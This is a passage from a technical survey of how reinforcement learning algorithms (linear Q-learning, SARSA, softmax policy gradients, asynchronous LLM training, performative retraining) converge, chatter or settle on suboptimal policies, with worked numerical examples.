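In their construction, the first feature is Q* itself, so the weights (1, 0) represent Q*. The second feature is the optimal value function for a different set of costs. The example has two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1, and γ = 0.75. The learner minimises costs, so its greedy action is the one with the lowest estimate. The next two tables give the costs and the probability of moving to state 0.

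| State, action | True cost | Cost behind the second feature | Probability that the next state is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.22 |
| 0, 1 | 1.03 | 4.49 | 0.61 |
| 1, 0 | 2.34 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 1, 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The optimal policy always takes action 1. With the weights (0, 1), the learner instead takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1. The two sets of costs agree on exactly those two state-action pairs, so almost all the data is consistent with the wrong weights.

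| State, action | Q* | Estimate with weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4.94 | 6.56 |
| 0, 1 | 2.92 | 8.57 |
| 1, 0 | 4.41 | 5.41 |
| 1, 1 | 1.92 | 3.68 |

(The value 6.56 follows from the costs and transition probabilities, although the paper prints 3.56.)

For the two pairs the learner usually visits, the estimates of 6.56 and 3.68 are the true costs of following its current policy. Its estimate for the action it avoids, action 1 in state 0, is extrapolated from the features and is too high at 8.57. Taking that action once and then returning to the current policy would cost 5.10, which is less than 6.56.

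With sharpness κ = 20 and exploration ε = 0.001, both solutions are stable. The second lies at (0.0076, 0.9942), close to (0, 1). A learner near it takes action 1 in state 0 on about 0.05 percent of its visits to that state, or less than once on average in 5,000 steps. Even infinitely many of these samples wouldn't correct the estimate, because two weights have to fit four entries and the frequently sampled pairs dominate the fit. In a table, rare samples would eventually correct the entry, since each entry has its own equation.

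Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times for 5,000 steps each from the weights (0.5, 0.6). They chose these weights so that about half the runs would end near each solution, which means the split doesn't measure how often such failures occur in general. From state 0, the policy at the second solution has an expected discounted cost of 6.56, more than twice the optimal policy's 2.92.

Under uniform sampling, Q* is the only solution in this example, and the mean update converges to it from every starting point. Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains this convergence. As ε rises from 0.001 to 1, the second, bad solution moves continuously to Q*. However, Meyn's theorem guarantees bounded weights at γ = 0.75 only for ε below 0.1, so a designer who raises exploration to avoid the bad solution can't rely on the theorem.

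Neither way of sampling is always better:

| Example | Uniform sampling | Near-greedy sampling |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one weight, rewards 1 and 2 | Weight diverges from any positive start | Converges from any positive start and prefers the better action |
| Two states, two weights, Q* representable | Converges to Q* | Converges to Q* or to a policy that costs more than twice as much from state 0 |

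The residual gradient method, which minimises the squared Bellman error by following its true gradient, also has two stable solutions in the same environment under near-greedy sampling, and one under uniform sampling. Mehta and Meyn recommend training several times, estimating how well each resulting policy performs, and keeping the best. This tests the policies directly, but it may still miss the optimum if every run ends in the same bad solution.

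### Why SARSA chatters

Linear SARSA uses the value of the action the learner actually takes next, so at any exploration rate its mean update has the same inward pull as that of greedy Q-learning. However, in experiments published in 1996, Gordon found that its estimates can chatter, meaning that they keep oscillating within a bounded region instead of settling.

*On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2023) reproduces this in Gordon's small test problem. The learner chooses between two actions. One leads to a state where the reward is −2 and the other to a state where it is −1, and then the episode ends. Each action has its own weight, but the two later states share a single weight. There is no discounting.

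Suppose ε = 0.1. If the learner prefers the worse action, it takes it 95 percent of the time and the shared weight approaches −1.95. If it prefers the better action, the shared weight approaches −1.05. In both cases, the estimates for the two actions approach the shared weight and therefore each other, so small errors determine which action looks better. Each time the preference changes, so does the value the shared weight approaches. According to Zhang and colleagues, Gordon argued that smaller steps or a lower discount factor only slow the chattering.

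Zhang and colleagues replaced ε-greedy with ε-softmax and found that SARSA still chattered at a temperature of 0.01. The chattering disappeared when they reduced all rewards to a tenth. When they instead multiplied the rewards by four, SARSA chattered but did not diverge. The effect of scaling makes sense because softmax depends on the ratio of the estimates to the temperature, so smaller rewards make the policy respond less strongly. These results come from single runs, because averaging over several can hide the oscillations.

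### When SARSA reaches a limit

Convergence proofs for linear SARSA use the same idea. If the policy responds weakly enough to changes in the estimates, a small change in the weights causes an even smaller change in the solution they are moving towards, and the weights converge. Perkins and Precup proved convergence in 2002 for a learner that fully evaluates each policy before changing it. Melo and colleagues proved it for a policy that changes at every step, and Zou and others added a convergence rate in 2019 for an algorithm that confines the weights to a ball.

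A policy that responds so weakly can't strongly favour good actions. If two actions have estimates between −10 and 10 and the softmax temperature is 100, neither ever has a probability above 55 percent. The learner may therefore converge only because its behaviour stays close to random.

Zhang and colleagues allow a stronger response if the rewards are small enough. They also confine the weights to a ball, of radius C. Let L be a number below 1 that is proportional to the policy's sensitivity times the largest reward, and let η measure how quickly the weights would approach their solution if the policy stayed fixed. The expected distance from a certain point w* then falls to at most

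6√2 L(1 + 4C) / [ η(1 − L) ]

Confinement alone guarantees a distance of at most 2C. For L = 0.01 and large C, the new bound is about 17 percent of 2C if η = 1, but exceeds 2C if η = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't address how well the policy performs, and that it guarantees convergence only to a region, even in the tabular case.

Chattering isn't necessarily harmful. Sutton listed it among the open problems of reinforcement learning in 1999. He described estimates that chatter near a good policy, thought this might be satisfactory in practice, and asked what theory could guarantee about its quality. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2015 project that used linear SARSA with ε = 0.01 to play Atari games.

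### Traps and oscillation under ε-greedy sampling

Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, explain how SARSA and Q-learning can chatter or get stuck. They divide the possible weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the ε-greedy policy is constant, so the mean update is linear in the weights. If the mean update is stable, it moves the weights towards a single target point.

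If a region contains its own target, the weights can settle there, even if the region's policy is bad. When several regions contain their own targets, the starting point and the noise determine where learning ends. If the targets of two neighbouring regions each lie across their common boundary, the updates on both sides push the weights towards the boundary. The weights then slide along it while the greedy policy keeps switching.

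Gopalan and Thoppe describe this sliding with a differential inclusion, which allows a set of directions at each point, because an ordinary differential equation can't describe it. At a boundary, the set contains every mixture of the neighbouring directions. For example, a number that moves down at speed 1 when it is positive and up at speed 1 otherwise converges to 0 with shrinking steps, although its update there is never 0. The inclusion allows it to stand still at 0, because standing still is a mixture of moving up and moving down. Gopalan and Thoppe prove that every possible long-run behaviour of the algorithm is also a possible long-run behaviour of the inclusion.

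Their theorem assumes that each state is a fresh draw from the long-run distribution of the current policy. Gopalan and Thoppe present this as an idealised replay buffer, while Zhang and colleagues object that such samples are hard to obtain when the policy changes at every step. But the behaviour doesn't depend on this idealisation, because Gopalan and Thoppe also observed it when they ran Q-learning with an actual replay buffer and a target network. Their problem had two states, two actions and two weights that could represent Q* exactly. All three runs started from the same weights, with an optimal greedy policy, but only one ended with an optimal policy. Another ended with a suboptimal policy, and the third kept switching between two suboptimal policies.

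The results for linear SARSA and for ε-greedy sampling differ in what they imply about the final policy:

| Result | How the policy changes | What happens to the weights | What follows for the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon, 2001 | ε-greedy, but fixed within each episode | Approach a bounded region | It may keep switching |
| Perkins and Precup, 2002 | Weak response, after full evaluation | Converge | It settles, with no guarantee that it is optimal |
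| Melo and colleagues | Weak response, at every step | Converge | It settles, but may be close to random |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stronger response, if rewards are small | Approach a region in expectation | No guarantee |
| Gopalan and Thoppe | ε-greedy, at every step | Follow the differential inclusion | It can be optimal, suboptimal or switching |

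## Policy gradients, which sample from the policy being changed

SARSA and Q-learning can chatter because a tiny change in the estimated values can flip the greedy action. Policy gradient methods avoid such jumps by adjusting the action probabilities directly, in steps meant to raise the expected reward. They usually sample from the policy they are changing, which makes each step correct on average. But a few unlucky samples can make the best action so rare that the learner never tries it.

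### Why the step is correct on average

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions with average rewards r₁ and r₂, and nothing carries over between rounds. Problems like this, with a single state, are known as bandits. The learner keeps a parameter θ for each action and picks the first action with the softmax probability

p = exp(θ₁) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂))

Its expected reward is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₂. Raising θ₁ slightly raises p at the rate p(1 − p), so the slope of the expected reward with respect to θ₁ is

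p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

The slope for θ₂ is the same with the opposite sign. The learner doesn't know r₁ and r₂, but it can estimate the slope from one sample. It takes an action, receives a reward R, and multiplies R by the slope of the logarithm of that action's probability. For θ₁, this gives (1 − p)R after the first action and −pR after the second. The average estimate is

p × (1 − p)r₁ + (1 − p) × (−p)r₂ = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

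which is exactly the slope.

This works only because the learner picks the actions with the same probabilities p and 1 − p that appear in the slope. Suppose p is 0.5, r₁ is 0.6 and r₂ is 1, so the slope is −0.1 and θ₁ should fall. If the data come from another policy that picks the first action 80 percent of the time, the average estimate is 0.14, and the learner moves towards the worse action. Importance weights, as in off-policy value learning, would correct the bias.

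### How a learner commits to a bad action

The factor p(1 − p) goes to zero as the policy becomes deterministic, whichever action it settles on. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that every deterministic policy is therefore a stationary point, where the slope is zero. So a proof that the learner reaches a stationary point gives almost no information about whether it found the best action.

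Unbiased estimates don't solve this problem, because they are correct only on average over all possible samples. If the first action is good but rarely taken, much of the evidence for it comes from the few samples that include it, and a run without any such samples provides no direct evidence about it.

Whether a run can go on missing the good action forever depends on how fast its probability falls. Suppose the probability starts at one half and halves after every miss. The chance of never trying the action is

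1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289

The first few draws largely decide the outcome. After ten misses in a row, the chance of missing forever is already 99.9 percent.

Now suppose that a learner that has not yet picked the action picks it on try t with probability 1/(t+1). As with the fatal action, the chance of not picking it in the first T tries is 1/(T+1), which goes to 0 as T grows, so the learner eventually picks the action with probability 1.

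### Natural gradients: fast when exact, risky when sampled

The natural policy gradient rescales the slope to compensate for the flatness of softmax near deterministic policies. With exact knowledge of the rewards, it adds η times each action's reward to that action's parameter, where η is the learning rate. If the good action has reward 1, the bad one has reward 0.5, and η is 1.39, the odds of choosing the good action double at every step, going from even to a million to one in 20 steps. With the ordinary gradient, the loss after t steps shrinks only as 1/t.

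Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, show that sampling reverses this ranking.

| | Ordinary softmax gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | Converges to the best action, loss shrinks as 1/t | Converges to the best action exponentially fast |
| Sampled from the current policy | Loss goes to zero in probability | Can converge to any action, including a bad one, with positive probability |

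A learner that samples sees only the reward of the action it took. To keep its estimate of the natural gradient unbiased, it divides that reward by the action's probability and adds η times the result to the action's parameter. In the example, each sample of the bad action raises its parameter by at least 1.39 × 0.5, or about 0.69, which at least halves the odds of the good action. If both actions start equally likely, about 33 percent of runs never try the good action.

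Under the ordinary gradient, sampling the bad action changes the parameters in proportion to the good action's probability p, so each further sample of the bad action reduces p by less as p shrinks. After a long run of t such samples, p is roughly 1/(2ηrt), where η is the step size and r is the bad action's reward. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the run must end.

Mei and colleagues generalise this comparison with the committal rate. For an action a, this is the largest α for which the combined probability of all other actions shrinks at least as fast as t^(−α) when the learner samples only a. It is 1 for the ordinary gradient and infinite for the natural gradient. They prove that an algorithm can converge to the best action with probability 1 only if its rate is at most 1 for every worse action. A low rate isn't sufficient, since a learner that never changes its policy has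 a rate of 0.

They also prove a trade-off for a broad class of algorithms that can tell good actions from bad ones only by sampling. If such an algorithm converges to the best action with probability 1, it has no chance of converging faster than 1/t. The analysis assumes that each action's reward is positive and never varies, so the failures come entirely from the randomness in which actions the learner samples.

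One remedy is to run the fast algorithm several times and keep the best result. If each run has a 33 percent chance of failure, the chance that four independent runs all fail is about 1.2 percent. Mei and colleagues suggest that the trade-off explains why practical algorithms related to the natural gradient, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), are so sensitive to the random seed.

### Baselines do more than reduce noise

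Practitioners usually subtract a number b, the baseline, from the reward before computing the update. This leaves the average step unchanged, because the baseline contributes p(1 − p)b with opposite signs for the two actions, and these terms cancel. The textbook purpose of a baseline is to reduce variance.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the baseline can also determine which action the learner converges to. Its example uses the natural gradient with two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 0. Subtracting a baseline of −1 changes the rewards to 2 and 1, so each action becomes more likely whenever the learner takes it. With this baseline, 5, 14 and 22 of 100 runs converged to the worse action at three increasing step sizes. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 changes the rewards to 0.5 and −0.5, so sampling either action makes the better one more likely.

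To separate this effect from variance, Chung and colleagues compared baselines that give the same variance because they lie equally far above and below the minimum-variance baseline. With three actions whose rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0, some runs with the lower baseline settled on the action with reward 0.7, while all 15 runs with the higher one reached the best action. They also prove that even the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal policy in a three-action problem. A baseline between the two highest rewards guarantees convergence to the optimal policy in that problem despite its higher variance, but choosing it requires knowing roughly what those rewards are.

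The pattern also appeared in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. When the baseline was 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to better returns but slower convergence.

A more common baseline is the policy's own expected reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, with this baseline and suitable step sizes, the sampled natural gradient converges to the best action with probability 1, and the expected loss shrinks as 1/t. The variance is still unbounded, so the benefit comes from less aggressive updates. The theorem uses the true expected reward in both the baseline and the step size, which a real learner would have to estimate.

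Chung and colleagues also restore convergence by sampling actions from a behaviour policy separate from the one being learned. The natural gradient with importance weights converges in probability to the best action for any bounded baseline if the behaviour policy gives every action a probability of at least εₜ at time t, and tεₜ² grows without limit. A constant εₜ satisfies this condition, as does one that shrinks as t^(−0.4), but one that shrinks as 1/t does not.

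### The ordinary gradient succeeds, eventually

The ordinary softmax gradient with a constant learning rate is also called the stochastic gradient bandit algorithm. In 2023, Mei and colleagues proved that it converges to the best action with probability 1 if the learning rate is small enough. The learning rate doesn't have to shrink, because the noise in the updates fades as the policy approaches a deterministic one.

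*Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant learning rate, provided rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same average reward. The main step is to show by contradiction that the learner keeps taking at least two actions forever. If it eventually took only one, then by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the probabilities of all other actions would have a finite sum over time. The parameters move in proportion to those probabilities, so they would stay bounded. But then every action's probability would stay above some positive number, and the sum would be infinite. A further argument shows that the best action is among those taken forever and that its probability goes to 1.

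Convergence can take a very long time when the learning rate η is large. Suppose two actions are equally likely and η is 100. One sample of the worse action, with reward 0.5, lowers the better action's probability from one half to about 2 × 10⁻²². The theorem still guarantees that the learner will try the better action again, but not within any practical training run. In the paper's simulations with four actions, all ten runs converged quickly at learning rates of 1 and 10. After a million steps, one of the ten runs was still far from optimal at a rate of 100, and three were at a rate of 1,000.

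Convergence doesn't ensure low regret. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) shows how regret depends on the learning rate η. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds when η is below a critical value, which is close to the gap Δ between the actions' average rewards. At Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the paper's bound on regret over a million rounds is about 120, compared with a regret of 100,000 for always taking the worse action.

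Above the critical learning rate, regret can grow as a power of the number of rounds T. In Baudry and colleagues' example, the worse action always gives a reward of 0, while the better one gives 1 or −1, with mean Δ. A few early rewards of −1 can make the better action so unlikely that the learner doesn't try it again within T rounds. With Δ = 0.1 and a learning rate η of 1, regret grows nearly as fast as T^0.9. Someone who doesn't know Δ can set η to √(ln T/T), which keeps regret on the order of √(T ln T) for two actions.

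More actions make the problem harder. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) studies a continuous-time version with two nearly equal leading actions and many much worse ones. While the bad actions lose probability, random differences between the two leaders grow, and the algorithm effectively picks one of them at random. Regret then grows linearly with time unless η is at most of order Δ². The number of bad actions in this construction grows with the logarithm of the time horizon, so the result is consistent with eventual convergence on any fixed problem.

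*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves an upper bound on regret for the ordinary discrete-time algorithm at learning rates this small. With ten actions, a smallest gap of 0.1, a largest gap of 1 and a million rounds, the largest permitted rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁶. At that rate the bound, ignoring its constant, is about 60 million, although regret can't exceed one million. Lattimore also reports that Baudry and colleagues found a small error in the 2023 argument for logarithmic regret, and expects a corrected version to give a slightly weaker bound.

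### Shared parameters and many states

When actions or states share parameters, policy gradient methods are usually guaranteed only to converge to a stationary point. According to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (2019), that point could be a local optimum or a saddle point, which is flat but not a maximum. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, identify properties of several classic control problems that rule out suboptimal stationary points, but general problems lack them.

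Shared features can trap the ordinary gradient even in a bandit with exactly known rewards. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives two problems that differ only in the features of actions 2 and 3. The policy is a softmax over weighted sums of the features.

| Action | Reward | Features in problem A | Features in problem B |
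|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 2 | 8 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 7 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | 6 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

In problem A, the weights (−1, −1) give the actions scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which is the correct order. The ordinary gradient reaches the reward of 9 from any start. In problem B, no weights produce the correct order. Ranking action 1 above action 2 requires a negative second weight, and ranking action 3 above action 4 requires a negative first weight, but two negative weights put action 3 above action 2. From some starting points, the ordinary gradient gets stuck at a reward of 8.

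The features fit the rewards about equally badly in both problems, so the size of the fitting error doesn't predict success. The right condition for success also depends on the algorithm. The natural gradient succeeds in both problems, but swapping the features of actions 1 and 2 in problem A makes it fail, while the ordinary gradient still succeeds.

Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* that the method converges to the best action with sampled rewards and any constant learning rate, if the features can rank the actions correctly and meet some further conditions. The further conditions matter because, in one of their examples, the gradient can get stuck even though the features represent the rewards exactly.

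With many states, the learner also needs data from the states that a good policy visits. The gradient weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, so states the policy rarely reaches hardly affect the update. Global guarantees therefore often depend on the distribution mismatch coefficient, which *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses to measure how hard exploration is. This coefficient is the largest ratio, across states, of how often a good comparison policy visits a state to how often training starts there. If the optimal policy spends 10 percent of its time in a state where only 0.1 percent of episodes start, the coefficient is at least 100. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the coefficient is finite only if the starting distribution covers every state that the comparison policy visits.

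Many implementations also weight states differently from the theory, which discounts later visits. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (2025) shows that, under a smoothness assumption, the learner keeps returning to points where the squared length of the suitably scaled true gradient is at most of order (1 − γ)². The bias is therefore small when γ is close to 1, although a small gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy.

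### Language models that learn from an older copy

Developers also use policy gradients to train large language models. The state is the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Generating long responses is slow, so many systems generate them on some machines while others update the model. By the time a response reaches the trainer, the model has changed, so the data is no longer on-policy. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that this happens even when nobody deliberately reuses old data, because the trainer keeps updating the model while responses are being generated and while they wait to be used. In one system, AReaL, different versions of the model can generate different parts of a single response.

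The standard correction, as *COPC* (2026) sets it out, multiplies each token's learning signal by the ratio

ρ = (token's probability under the current model) / (its probability under the older copy)

The signal is an advantage A, which estimates how much better the outcome was than expected. Because large ratios make updates noisy, PPO-style training clips them to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and maximises

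min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Suppose ε is 0.2 and A is 1. Once ρ exceeds 1.2, raising the token's probability further no longer increases the objective, so the token stops contributing to the update. If A is −1, the token stops contributing once ρ falls below 0.8. Clipping limits how much one batch of old data can change the policy, but it also biases the update.

As in off-policy value learning, correcting each token separately leaves a bias, while multiplying the ratios of all earlier tokens can give extreme weights. If each ratio in a 1,000-token response is 1.01, the product is about 21,000. GSPO and M2PO are two compromises. GSPO clips a length-adjusted ratio for the whole response, while M2PO drops tokens with extreme ratios until the remaining ratios vary little enough.

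A ratio can't correct for a response that the older copy never generated, because there is no sample to reweight. More generally, training doesn't directly reinforce or correct behaviour that a model never produces during training, whatever the cause.

The ratio may be unreliable. *Stale but Stable* (2026) explains that it reflects both real changes in the policy and differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model, including low-precision arithmetic. The paper argues that one clipping range for all tokens is either too strict for reliable data or too loose for very stale data. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) adds that the model version needed for a clean correction may no longer be available, which makes it unclear what the ratio measures.

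Experiments suggest that training can tolerate very stale data with the right correction. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) warns that stale data can make a policy collapse, partly because of thresholds that don't account for how uncertain the model was about each token. A method that adjusts for this uncertainty trained stably on data up to 30 versions old. It matched GRPO, a common method that scores each response against others to the same prompt, and ran 2.6 times as fast as GRPO without stale data. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test for search agents, it scored 6.9 percent higher than the best competing asynchronous method.

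*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) tested clipping and dropping extreme ratios on grade-school maths problems, with data 12 updates old and thresholds of 2 and 8. It reports that extreme ratios become more common as models grow, so developers have to retune the threshold for new models and delays.

Clipping can be harmful. *AsyncOPD* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates responses and learns from a teacher's assessment of them, using data up to 64 updates old. Clipping helped when the trainer used advantages computed from the older student. When the trainer recomputed them with the current student, extreme ratios became less common, and clipping removed useful signal. Recomputing the advantages without clipping worked best, and more elaborate corrections, including M2PO, did not improve on it.

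## Retraining on data that the deployed model has shaped

A learner that picks its own actions changes which data it collects, but not how the environment responds to each action. A deployed prediction model can change that response. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and ask what happens when the model's owner keeps retraining it on data it has influenced.

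### Stable and optimal predictions

Suppose a company publishes a prediction θ of some quantity, and the quantity then averages 1 + sθ, where s measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. After each round, the company publishes the average it just observed as its next prediction, because that value minimises squared error on the data from that round. With s = 0.5 and a first prediction of 0, the next predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2.

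The only prediction that matches the outcome it produces is 1/(1 − s), and each retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from that value by s. Retraining therefore converges from any start if s lies between −1 and 1. At s = 1.2, the predictions starting from 0 are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and grow without bound, although a prediction of −5 would match the outcome it produces.

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that results from deploying it, so that retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that *it* would produce. With squared error and constant noise, the prediction of 2 is both. But suppose the quantity z is itself a cost, such as a delay, and the loss is (z − θ)² + z. Retraining takes the data as given, so the added z makes no difference to it and the stable prediction is still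 2. Leaving out the constant noise, the loss after deploying θ is

(1 − 0.5θ)² + 1 + 0.5θ

This is 2 at the stable prediction and 1.75 at the optimum, θ = 1. The optimal prediction is 0.5 too low, but it shortens the delay.

Even when only accuracy counts, retraining can settle on a different forecast from the one that minimises error after deployment. Suppose an event has probability 0.05 + 0.9f once someone has published the forecast f. Retraining converges to 0.5, the only forecast that equals the probability it produces. Its expected squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 1 would make the event happen 95 percent of the time, for an error of 0.05. A system that minimised its error after deployment would therefore push the event towards near-certainty, because that makes it easier to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, from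 2025, proves more generally that a predictor can be calibrated, with stated probabilities that match observed frequencies, and still have the highest possible loss after deployment.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem uses three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data responds. Changing the model's parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε in earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
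- The strong convexity γ is the minimum rate at which the slope of the loss rises with the parameters. A large γ means a sharply defined minimum.
- The smoothness β is the maximum rate at which that slope changes with the parameters or the data.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance from it by at most εβ/γ. Changing the deployed model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, so the slope of the loss at the old minimum changes by at most εβ. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit, the new minimum is at most εβ/γ from the old one. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, as in the first example.

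The theorem needs all of its assumptions. Suppose the loss is yθ, which has no curvature because it is linear in θ. If θ must lie between −1 and 1 and the outcome y is 0.001θ, retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, even though the model barely affects the data. Retraining can also fail to converge when the outcome changes abruptly with the prediction. If the outcome is 1 when the prediction is at most 0.5 and 0 when it is higher, retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and no single prediction is stable. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to such a jump in Wisconsin's public schools, where students' chances of graduating depend on which side of a cutoff their predicted risk falls.

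Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. This bound is useful only when sensitivity is low. In the forecast example it is 1.8, which rules nothing out because forecasts range from 0 to 1.

### Stronger feedback

A penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge when the feedback is too strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds a penalty δθ² to the squared error, which turns the update in the first example into

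θ ← (1 + sθ)/(1 + δ)

Retraining with the penalised loss converges whenever |s| is below 1 + δ. At s = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, predictions settle at 3.33, while the outcome then averages 5. The prediction is therefore stable but 1.67 too low.

Hardt argues that retraining can preserve the ranking of items even when it distorts their predicted values. If clicks depend 90 percent on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10 percent on its quality, retraining eventually ranks items by quality. This result assumes equally strong feedback for every item. If item A has quality 1 and feedback 0.2, and item B has quality 0.8 and feedback 0.6, their predictions converge to 1.25 and 2, so the worse item ranks first. Hardt notes this problem and shows how to estimate each item's feedback from the changes over two successive retrainings.

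Farina and Perdomo assume nothing about how the data responds to the model, but their guarantee is for a mixture of models instead of a single one. If the learner uses a no-regret algorithm and then picks at random among the T models it has deployed, the mixture is stable up to an error of regret divided by T. In the example with the jump at 0.5, retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest round, brings the predictions ever closer to 0.5. Finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete above the threshold ε = γ/β, so computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm for it, and using mixtures avoids this obstacle. A follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), finds stable mixtures with fewer deployments.

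This guarantee, like ordinary regret against an opponent who reacts, measures the loss of the alternatives on data that they would not have produced. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can even maximise the loss after deployment, and they leave open the question of when stability and optimality coincide.

### Data with a memory

People may respond to earlier models as well as the current one. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) gives an example where the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, with d the previous outcome. Retraining sets θ equal to d, so each round multiplies the error by 2ε. Convergence therefore requires ε < 1/2, instead of ε < 1 when the outcome depends only on the current model.

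Waiting for the data to settle before each retraining doesn't relax this limit. With θ fixed, the outcome settles at (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε), so the long-run feedback is ε/(1 − ε), which is also below 1 only if ε < 1/2. At ε = 0.4, each retraining cuts the error by a third if the learner waits and by a fifth if it retrains every round. In Brown and colleagues' simulation of loan applicants who react at different speeds, waiting required fewer retrainings when feedback was weak or moderate, but always took more time overall.

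### Policies that change their environment

In performative reinforcement learning, the deployed policy changes the rewards and transition probabilities of the MDP. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) uses a single-state example to show that a stable policy need not be optimal. If the policy takes action *a* with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for action *a* and 1/2 + εθ for action *b*. Always taking *b* is stable and gives a reward of 1/2 per step. Taking *a* with probability 1/4 gives an expected reward of 1/2 + ε/8 per step, because occasional use of *a* raises the reward for *b*.

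They prove that retraining converges if the learner pays a large enough penalty on its squared discounted visit counts. The required strength is

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ)/(1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor again, and εᵣ and εₚ are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must exceed about 2 million. If there are four actions and no reward exceeds 1, the penalty is then at least 2.5 million, while total discounted reward is at most 10. The theorem thus guarantees convergence to a policy that all but ignores reward, though weaker penalties may work in practice.

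Retraining can also get stuck at a suboptimal policy without diverging. In a simulation in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward for an action equals the probability that the deployed policy takes it. With four actions, every action earns 0.25 while the uniform policy is deployed, so no other policy appears better and retraining stays there. Any deterministic policy would earn 1 per step once deployed. The paper's own algorithm, which estimates how the environment responds to changes in the policy, does move away from the uniform policy.

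Paul and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Stochastic Mirror Descent Under Iterate-Dependent Markov Noise*, also try to minimize the loss after deployment. Mirror descent is a form of gradient descent that measures distance in a way suited to the permitted solutions, such as probabilities that sum to 1. Each sample comes from a Markov chain whose transition rule depends on the current estimate. Under the two classical step-size conditions and some regularity assumptions, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the set of stationary points of the loss after deployment. If that loss is smooth and convex, the number of samples needed grows at the same rate as with independent data.

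The crucial assumption is that the sampled slopes average to the slope of the deployed loss, including the model's effect on the data. In the delay example at θ = 2, the slope on fixed data is 0, so retraining stops, but the deployed loss has slope 0.5. To measure this slope, the company must know how the delay responds to its prediction. A policy gradient learner in a fixed environment can measure the slope of its loss because it can compute its action probabilities, but a bank doesn't know how its borrowers will react. The deployed loss also may not be convex. In the forecast example, the worst forecast, 0.5, is a stationary point, so a learner guaranteed to converge to the stationary set could still converge to it.

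### Models trained on their own output

A generative model that retrains only on its own output has feedback of strength 1. It would reproduce itself exactly if it had unlimited samples, so every model would be stable. With finite samples, each generation adds errors that no outside data corrects. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the resulting decline in performance when successive generations train on more and more synthetic data.

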